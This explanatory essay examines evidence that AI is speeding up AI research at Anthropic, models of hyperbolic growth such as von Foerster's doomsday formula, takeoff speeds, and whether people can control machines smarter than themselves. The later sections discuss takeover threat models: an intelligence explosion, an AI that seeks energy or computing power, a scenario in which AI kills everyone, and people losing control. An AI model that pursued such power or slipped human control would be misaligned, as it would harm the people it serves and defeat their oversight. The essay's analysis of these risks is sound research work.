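Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known figures of this kind in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code a day as a few years earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged. It also reports that Claude succeeded on 76 per cent of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May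 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026.

These numbers are Anthropic's own, and *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who saw in the company's text "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also wrote "We are not there yet" about recursive self-improvement, which it defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. This definition is stricter than one that counts any loop in which AI helps, and AI was clearly helping by mid-2026.

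Code has become easier to produce, so researchers probably write more of it for each result, including programs they would once have skipped. Eight times as much code therefore probably represents less than eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that under standard economic models the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents make an individual researcher more than twice as productive. His calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. The assumption about quality may not hold, because METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

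Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work with AI are also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes that AI provides a fourfold speed-up if the company would be equally happy to give up AI and have all its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times their normal speed. According to the article, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing that much. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Mythos was announced, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast a few months later.

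By October, Anthropic staff were reporting about twelve in informal emoji polls on Slack, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably.

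### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study so far of AI speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They saw test scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

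Most of the team concluded that, at least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how difficulty varies among the test tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because its competitors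 tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. On the simplest reading, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and with AI it was twice as fast. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

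Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors go faster. METR therefore believed it had a stronger case than it could publish, and readers have to trust its judgement.

Anthropic's own estimate was only a little lower. Its August risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). Brinsa reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, so describing it as less than two is correct but not very helpful. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the Associated Press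 article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup, so the difference between just under two and two matters. Under the policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating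 AI research right now*, 2026).

### From a doubling of progress back to the researchers

If a large gain in coding leads to only a smaller gain in model progress, doubling the pace of capability progress requires a much larger initial gain. Cotra estimates its size by working backwards from the doubling. Capability progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and training runs are growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress without extra chips takes nine times as much labour.

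The same steps can be applied to METR's other estimates:

| Speed of capability progress | Speed of algorithmic progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the old rate | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Cotra allows for a range of assumptions and estimates a factor of about ten, partly because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. She compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. Hiring more people would probably not have the same effect.

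She notes that her figure is surprisingly close to the staff's own estimate of twelve. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because her calculation could have produced anything from about 3 to 25 within METR's stated uncertainty, and the staff's number came from an emoji poll. The direction of her argument is still sound. If AI is responsible for most of a real doubling in capability progress, it must be making researchers far more than twice as productive, unless labour matters much more than experiments.

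### Time horizons

METR's better-known measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, covers many companies and doesn't depend on access to their internal data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with Rein, who co-wrote the paper. The model itself may finish a task of that length in minutes, and it fails about half of them.

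METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, or rose a little more than threefold a year. After it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in early 2026, the recent trend was much steeper, at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The article forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers have been expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of their computing budget, and that share can't keep growing as quickly once it is large.

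The task set is the measure's main weakness. Once a model can do nearly all of the tasks, its horizon depends on a handful of the longest, and a few lucky successes can shift the result a lot. The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, and success on them is easy to check, which is seldom true of decisions about what research is worth doing. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to using the chart to argue that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

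Ord pointed out that even an infinite time horizon would not mean unlimited intelligence. An infinite horizon at the 50 per cent level would mean even less, because a model could have one and still fail half the tasks at every length.

### Whether progress has left its earlier trend

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress has accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematical ability. It fitted different curves to each measure and checked how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seem to have caused the acceleration. People developed that method, so this kind of acceleration can happen without a self-improvement loop.

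Anthropic's more recent acceleration looked at first like a single jump. The company calculated that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above its earlier trend, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model arrived about five months early. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about one point above that trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos might just be a larger model, in which case later models could return towards a slower pace.

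The unreleased models have made that explanation less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change. But the newer internal models continue along a steeper trend, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic's progress now looks more like a lasting increase in its rate of improvement than a one-time gain.

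Two readings of the rate can show that it has risen, but not whether it is still rising. Cotra's calculation treats a steady rise on the index as exponential growth in effective computing power. On that assumption, a steeper straight line means faster exponential growth, which doesn't require a growth exponent above 1.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

A self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating without faster growth in chips or staff. For AI research to reach that point, Cunningham and colleagues calculated, each extra point on Epoch's index would have to make the research about 15 per cent more productive. Engineers' reports implied a gain of about 9 per cent per point.

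METR's findings allow a rough update. Anthropic's index rose by about 26 points in the year to October 2026, 1.9 times its earlier pace. If researchers went from no help to the twelvefold speed-up reported in the Slack polls in that time, each point made them about 10 per cent more productive, which is below the threshold. But if the spring estimate of 1.6 was also right, most of the gain came in about half a year, or 13 points, and each point made them about 17 per cent more productive, which is above it. Neither calculation is very reliable, because both combine one analyst's estimate with an emoji poll and assume that the two indexes have the same scale. The available measures of how much AI helps researchers are too crude to show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

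Some of the gain may also be temporary. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes part of the speed-up to better tools and to people learning to work with AI. A company can reorganise its work around AI agents only once, and that gain doesn't depend on each model being better than the last.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: more capable models have to provide more research labour, that labour has to produce more effective research, and that research has to produce more capable models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the capability index brought a large rise in useful work. He has raised his estimates of the other two only slightly.

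His evidence bears on the sceptical argument that extra labour is useless without extra experiments, which one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates supported. If METR is right that progress doubled mainly because AI added labour, that argument is wrong. A looser bottleneck could still stop the acceleration later. Epoch AI's comparison with manufacturing put the maximum at about six times the present speed of research, and Anthropic's algorithms have probably sped up by less than that. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details, so sceptics have little to examine.

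AI research does not yet run by itself, and the best evidence is what the models still can't do. Chan and Huamani report METR's understanding that AI could not yet achieve much on its own in the most important stages of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that this could soon change. People still make the crucial contributions, and most of AI's benefit comes from helping them work faster.

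Sceptics can also point to research outside the AI companies. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found, from public records up to August, that the discovery of security flaws in software had accelerated sharply and that of mathematical results somewhat, but that the discovery of better-optimised algorithms had not changed dramatically. Brand's *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) found that academic preprints did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Each researcher was credited on more papers, but mostly because papers had more co-authors. These findings are a good reason to doubt that AI had transformed science in general by the summer. They are weaker evidence about the loop, because academics don't have the unreleased models or the computing power that AI companies use, and companies don't have to publish what they find. The finding about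 mathematics is also probably out of date.

In interviews with 25 AI researchers, published in March 2026, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at the leading laboratories. People inside the laboratories have an interest in believing that their work is momentous, but they also see the evidence that METR could not publish. On the narrower question of whether AI would soon speed up progress, the more cautious outsiders' predictions have been too low so far. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

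Forecasts of what comes next have diverged. In February, Kwa used a simple model to predict that AI would do 99 per cent of AI research and development by about 2032. In November, Mowshowitz quoted an extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data that reaches nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson thinks it "could go either way". But he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerates after that, and he doesn't think people could cope with that pace either.

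## Whether a singularity would break earlier patterns of growth

Growth reaches a mathematical singularity by following one rule for long enough. In the equation dA/dt = kA², the percentage growth rate stays proportional to A right up to the moment A becomes infinite. Anyone who knows k and the present value of A can therefore calculate the whole course in advance, including the date of the singularity.

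A growth law with a finite-time singularity predicts that a quantity will become infinite at a particular date. No population, economy or stock of computers can be infinite, so the real quantity must depart from the predicted curve by that date at the latest. The break with the past is whatever stops the explosive growth, since the explosive growth itself follows the earlier pattern.

### The population singularity of November 2026

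One such date has just passed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The power is so close to 1 that the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026, so each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. The formula comes from the growth equation with r at about 2, where the growth rate rises in proportion to the population. Most animals compete for food as they become more crowded. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that people are different because they can communicate, so a larger population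 cooperates better and grows faster.

The choice of day was a joke. In Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The formula was serious, and it is easy to check. The table uses mid-year populations from FRED's *Population, Total for World* for 1960 and from Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050* for the other years.

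| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 1.15 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.8 | 3.7 |

The world had about 8.3 billion people on the date the formula gave for the singularity. Even if that date is moved to the middle of 2032 to allow for the margin of error, the formula, with its other constants unchanged, still gives more than 15 billion people for 2020, about twice the real number.

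Sources disagree by about fifteen years on when population growth stopped following the doomsday formula. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms finds that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern writes in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that population began to fall behind the formula in about 1993. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the evident divergence to the late 1970s.

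The accounts mostly agree once the size of the population is distinguished from its speed of growth. If all the land on Earth were divided equally, each person's share on von Foerster's curve would shrink by about 0.8 hectares every decade until nothing was left. The real share shrank by 0.88 hectares in the 1960s, faster than the formula, and then by 0.68, 0.52 and 0.37 in the next three decades. Growth therefore fell behind the formula in the 1970s, but population was already above the formula's figure and stayed above it until the early 1990s.

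The percentage growth rate had already peaked in 1963, at just over 2 per cent a year, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. At that rate, the population doubles in about 35 years. On the formula, the doubling time should have shrunk to five years by 2016 and to only half a year by the close of 2025, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960* objects that even in ideal conditions people could at most double their number each generation. The exact limit is debatable, because couples who each raised eight children would quadruple the population in a generation, but children always take years to become parents. That delay is the minimum generation time that keeps Ord's loops from reaching infinity.

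However, growth slowed long before it reached any such limit, as people had fewer children. Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population, and *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that he expected some kind of regulating mechanism to hold numbers down. The 1960 paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half. The global birth rate is now roughly half of what it was in 1960, although no such mechanism was ever built.

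A growth rule that predicts a singularity on a given date must fail by that date at the latest. The population rule failed about half a century earlier, for a reason its formula did not include. The fitted date is not very stable either. Von Foerster and his colleagues estimated that Charlemagne, using the population data of his time, could have predicted doomsday only to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) also criticizes such fits in general because the date can shift a lot with the choice of the last data point.

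Growth can also depart from a formula by becoming faster than the formula predicts. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's curve as an approximation that holds only while the feedback from population to growth is weak. Near the singularity, the feedback is strong and the approximation fails. The equation it approximates has even stronger feedback than the curve, so its solution would reach infinity sooner. Predicting whether growth will rise above or fall below the curve therefore requires knowing what drives the growth.

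### One long trend or several

Someone who thinks an explosion would break with the past needs a view of what the past pattern was, and there are several candidates.

Ray Kurzweil sees the singularity as a continuation of a smooth acceleration in progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that the rate of progress doubles every decade. At that pace, the first decade of this century brings 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, the second brings 40, and the tenth more than 10,000, for a total of about 20,000 over the century. Individual technologies level off, but new ones replace them, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and the overall trend continues. Kurzweil later dated the singularity to 2045. He also called it "a rupture in the fabric of human history". The two views are compatible, because progress can follow the same trend and still lead to a way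 of life that people would not recognise.

The improvement in computing that Kurzweil cites is well documented, but progress as a whole has no agreed unit. He measured it partly by the shrinking gaps between milestones, from the first cells to the personal computer. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so almost any list of milestones will cluster near the present.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a testable cause for the acceleration. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), he assumed that each person has some small chance of inventing something, so more people produce more inventions. For most of history, better technology meant more food, and more food meant more people rather than richer ones. If the population that technology can support is proportional to the level of technology, and technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people,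 then the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's rule. Ord summarises the evidence as showing that population growth over the last million years has been roughly proportional to the number of people alive.

Kremer also found something close to a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island. If more people mean more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. By about 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out long before. This order fits the theory, but there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

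David Roodman extended this approach from population to the value of everything the world produces. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he took estimates reaching back thousands of years and fitted them with a hyperbolic model that includes random shocks. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output, but he took the result as a sign that long-run growth has been unstable and that the steady growth of recent generations is a poor guide to what is possible.

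But output has not followed a hyperbola recently. World growth is slower now than it was in the 1960s, whereas on a hyperbola it would be much faster. Kremer's own model includes a possible explanation. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, people become richer, and above a certain income they have fewer children. Technology still improves, but it no longer increases the number of inventors, which breaks the feedback loop.

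If AI can do research, better technology could again produce more researchers. These would run in data centres and would not take twenty years to grow up. On this view, an intelligence explosion would restore an old pattern, and the steady growth since the middle of the twentieth century would be the exception. This is the best argument for taking hyperbolic growth seriously after the failure of the doomsday formula, because it explains both the old acceleration and its end. It does not supply an exponent for AI research, which depends on how λ compares with β and not on past birth rates.

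The historical record cannot settle whether growth ever followed a single law. On von Foerster's curve, one rule has population doubling in the first thousand years AD and then growing fifteenfold in the next 960. For this reason, *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) calls the apparently sudden take-off of modern growth an illusion created by hyperbolic growth. It finds hyperbolic growth over two million years, with a few interruptions.

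Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds several laws in similar data. In his fits, population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years. It then accelerated gently along a curve with a singularity in the year 3130. Around 1693 the speed of growth quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and the singularity moved up to 2030. He thinks growth left this last curve after 2000, later than the land shares suggest, and predicts that population will peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion, a number the world has already passed. The change he finds around 1700 is more convincing than the peak he predicts, but population figures for early centuries are reconstructions, and starting a new curve whenever the old one stops fitting will usually produce a good fit.

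The economist Robin Hanson also thinks growth has followed several laws. His *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes history as a series of steady growth rates with fairly quick changes between them. The hunting and gathering economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy every 909 years, and the industrial economy, once fully established, every 6.3 years. The farming economy thus grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. If another mode arrives and is faster by a similar ratio, the economy will double every nine to sixteen days.

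Growth is regular within each mode, and no mode contains a singularity. A new mode can also begin without a jump in output. Suppose a new sector makes up a thousandth of the world economy and doubles every two weeks. It will be as large as the rest of the economy after 20 weeks, but output rises smoothly throughout, and the total grows by only about 3 per cent in the first ten weeks. Hanson's forecast of the next doubling time has much weaker support than his description of the past, since it extrapolates from two transitions.

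In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a singularity would follow earlier patterns of growth. Hanson relied on the record of earlier transitions. He expected a new mode of growth to spread through much of the world economy, because innovation mostly consists of many small improvements that firms copy, sell and combine. Yudkowsky thought the record was a poor guide because human brains had stayed much the same throughout. He argued that once a machine could redesign the mind that does the inventing, a single project might improve too quickly for the rest of the world to copy it.

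They both thought growth could become vastly faster than ever before, and they mainly disagreed about where this would happen. The answer depends largely on whether intelligence rests on a few deep insights, which one team might find, or on a large body of knowledge and skill that no team could assemble alone. METR's finding that one company had roughly doubled its pace does not settle this, because its competitors may have sped up by a similar amount.

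Hanson's growth modes and Kremer's feedback loop are older models that both allow for explosive growth, so Vinge's claim that the old models must be discarded goes too far if it is about equations. But a growth curve describes very little of human affairs. Someone who knew only how fast output would grow in the nineteenth century could not have predicted trade unions or compulsory schooling from that.

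Yakovenko compares the time scale of population growth with a human lifetime, which gives Vinge's "rules" a more definite meaning. Ten thousand years ago, population took far longer than a lifetime to grow noticeably, so people could live by what their grandparents had known. In hyperbolic growth, the time scale equals the time left until the singularity, so it eventually becomes shorter than a lifetime. Laws, careers and schooling all assume that the world will stay recognisable for a certain number of years. Growth can break those rules without any change in its equation, if it becomes faster than they allow for.

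### How slow a slow takeoff would be

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined "slow" and "fast" takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by how quickly world output doubles. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year and doubles in about 23 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19 per cent a year. If the next doubling took two years and the one after it took one, output would be eight times as large after seven years, an increase that would take 70 years at the present rate. Even this counts as a slow takeoff. If a government took the first five of those years to pass a law and set up a regulator, the economy would be about three times as large by the time it finished.

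Slow takeoff is compatible with a finite-time singularity. On a hyperbola with r = 2, each doubling takes half of the remaining time. The four-year doubling therefore starts eight years before the singularity and ends four years before it, while the first one-year doubling starts two years before it. Output would pass Christiano's test with two years to spare while still heading for infinity. A switch to one of Hanson's growth modes could fail the test without a singularity. In the example of the sector that doubles every two weeks, the first four-year doubling and the first one-year doubling would finish within days of each other.

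Christiano expected a slow takeoff, mainly because before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI system, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one that is already worth a lot of money. The usual objection is that a modest change in the brain between chimpanzees and humans made an enormous difference to what the species could do. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so a large gain could be easy to reach and still go unused. AI companies do select for useful abilities, so they should pick up such gains as they become available. This argument is persuasive for gains that developers know how to look for, but less so for abilities that nobody can measure in advance.

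He also pointed out that a slow takeoff is no reason to relax. For any given arrival date of superhuman AI, a slow takeoff means more change before that date, because weaker systems will have been transforming the economy for years.

The test uses world output, which may be the wrong measure. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) presents two forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more by the end of the decade, which would double output in under three years. Yudkowsky expected growth of about 5 per cent a year to continue until AI killed everyone within seconds. In his scenario, AI capability runs far ahead of the economy. Such a gap could also open without a jump in capability, if a company used its best systems for research instead of selling them, or if customers and regulators took years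 to adopt them. Whether output took off quickly would then depend partly on business decisions and law.

### How often technologies jump

None of these growth laws requires a jump off the trend, but jumps do happen. *Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to count them in 38 technological trends, such as the size of ships and the span of bridges. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the record bridge length had been rising by one metre a year, a bridge 100 metres longer than the previous record would be a jump of about 100 years.

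They found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. One of the ten was the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship whose tonnage no ship exceeded until 1901. Another was the arrival of the first nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as conventional explosives. A jump like these may or may not come with a new growth law. Shipbuilding caught up with the *Great Eastern* and went on much as before, while nuclear weapons soon became far more powerful still.

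On average, each trend had about one of these very large jumps per thousand years, or roughly a 1 per cent chance in any given decade. The true rate for an ordinary technology is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But AI has many measures, so a jump on at least one of them would be much less surprising than a jump on a particular one chosen beforehand.

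These base rates count against predicting a sudden leap without a specific reason. They are only partly reassuring, because a jump measured in years depends on how fast the trend was already moving. The smallest jumps on AI Impacts' list were worth ten years of progress, so Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that arrived about five months ahead of its trend, would fall far short. But ten years of progress in AI is a far bigger change than ten years of progress in bridges. If a field moves quickly enough, something dangerous could arrive without any break in the trend.

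### The breaks an explosion implies

Growth during an intelligence explosion can be very fast and still smooth at every moment, so an explosion does not imply a sudden break from the trend. It may look like one to anyone who measures it infrequently, and companies add to this effect by releasing models in steps.

A singularity implies a new growth law in one sense. In Ord's model, the exponent is below 1 while a constant number of people do the research. In an intelligence explosion, it rises above 1 once AI does the research, so growth relative to size speeds up instead of slowing down. AI takes over the work gradually, so the change need not happen on a particular date.

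Whether a singularity would break the earlier rules depends on how much those rules include. In Bostrom's equation, growth is close to exponential while outsiders do most of the work of improving the system, and close to hyperbolic once the system does most of it. A forecaster who had seen only the early phase would think the law had changed, although the same equation describes both phases. Kremer's loop leads to the same conclusion over a longer period, since explosive growth would be new compared with the last sixty years but not compared with the last ten thousand.

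If the explosion follows a law with a finite-time singularity, growth must depart from that law before the date of the singularity, so the pattern must change again. The departure can come early and undramatically, as it did with the doomsday formula, or late, after the quantity has risen by many orders of magnitude.

Hyperbolic growth does not imply that change becomes unpredictable. Given the constants, it is as easy to calculate as any other kind of growth, though a small error in the exponent moves the predicted date of the singularity by years. Whether people could predict what a much smarter machine would do is a separate question.

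Rapid growth does not imply a change in who makes decisions unless the definition of a singularity includes one. Thorstad includes it in the hypothesis he wants to refute, in which growth continues until human destiny is "firmly in control of artificial agents". That is a fair summary of what many advocates believe, but it combines a claim about growth with a claim about power. The growth equations have variables for capability, labour, computing power and time, but none for who makes decisions.

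## Whether control requires predicting a smarter machine

Vernor Vinge met the problem of predicting a smarter mind while writing fiction. He once tried something close to the story of the first person with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's letter of rejection, which Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes, began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The strong event-horizon thesis turns this difficulty into an argument about the future, and one more step makes it an argument about control:

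1. To know what a smarter mind will do, you have to be at least as smart yourself.
2. Once machines are smarter than people, people cannot know what the machines will do.
3. Those machines will shape the future, so the future is unknowable.
4. Nobody can control what they cannot predict, so people will lose control.

Yudkowsky's version of the thesis ends with the third step, and Vinge didn't rely on the fourth either. Vinge despaired of control for other reasons, one being that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals. The fourth step is still worth testing, because without it we can't infer from the end of predictability who makes the decisions.

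### Moves and outcomes

The first step is right about chess moves. If a spectator could always say where Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, would move next, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves herself. Its programmers therefore had to give up foreseeing its moves to build a program that played better than they did. The exceptions are games simple enough for people to play perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence could do no better than draw against anyone who knows the basic strategy.

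A chess player who can't foresee a stronger opponent's moves can still foresee the result, which the argument overlooks. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, puts his own Elo rating at about 1100. He estimates his chance of beating a master rated 2200 at 1 in 500, and of beating Magnus Carlsen, rated 2853, at 1 in 24,000. Against the program Stockfish 14, rated about 3549, the same formula gives about 1 in 1.3 million. The formula is crude for gaps this large, but he can clearly be surer of the result against stronger opponents, even though he can foresee less of their play. In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity (Ep. 22)*, Kasparov gave this as the reason top players no longer play against machines: "It's useless because you know the outcome."

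Yudkowsky calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. We become less sure of an agent's exact actions and surer of where they will lead. Arbital illustrates it with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength she missed, and she should expect Deep Blue to do even better than she had thought, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Her expectations differ because she knows that Deep Blue is good at finding winning moves, which a list of probabilities for the next move can't express.

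Such forecasts depend on knowing an agent's goal and abilities. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well and knows the roads. If he didn't know what his friend wanted, he couldn't predict where they would end up, however skilled the driver. Some predictions are still possible without knowing the goal. Arbital suggests that people who found a well-designed alien machine could recognise cables for carrying power without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, we might predict that an AI system will seek energy or computing power before we know its goal.

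Chess is a favourable case for prediction because everyone knows the goal and the rules. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. In the wider world, a smarter agent may use facts that people have not discovered. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would understand a plan to bring in cold river water, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, even if they studied it beforehand. So we might be able to predict that a superintelligence would reach its goal, but not how it would do so or what damage it would cause on the way.

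The fourth step, from unpredictability to loss of control, fails because people can control a system without predicting everything it will do. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a thermostat set to 20 degrees. Nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, since that depends on the weather and the number of people in the room, yet whoever sets the dial controls the temperature. Being able to predict an outcome also doesn't guarantee control over it. An amateur playing Stockfish can predict the result almost perfectly but can't change it.

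She could, however, change the starting position. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a strong amateur, beat Stockfish 16 on his first attempt when it started a rook down. He also reports "getting crushed" by a version of another program, Leela, that specialises in playing without its queen. Extra resources can make up for a gap in skill, but a machine that has practised playing at a disadvantage may need a much bigger handicap.

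### The limits that would remain

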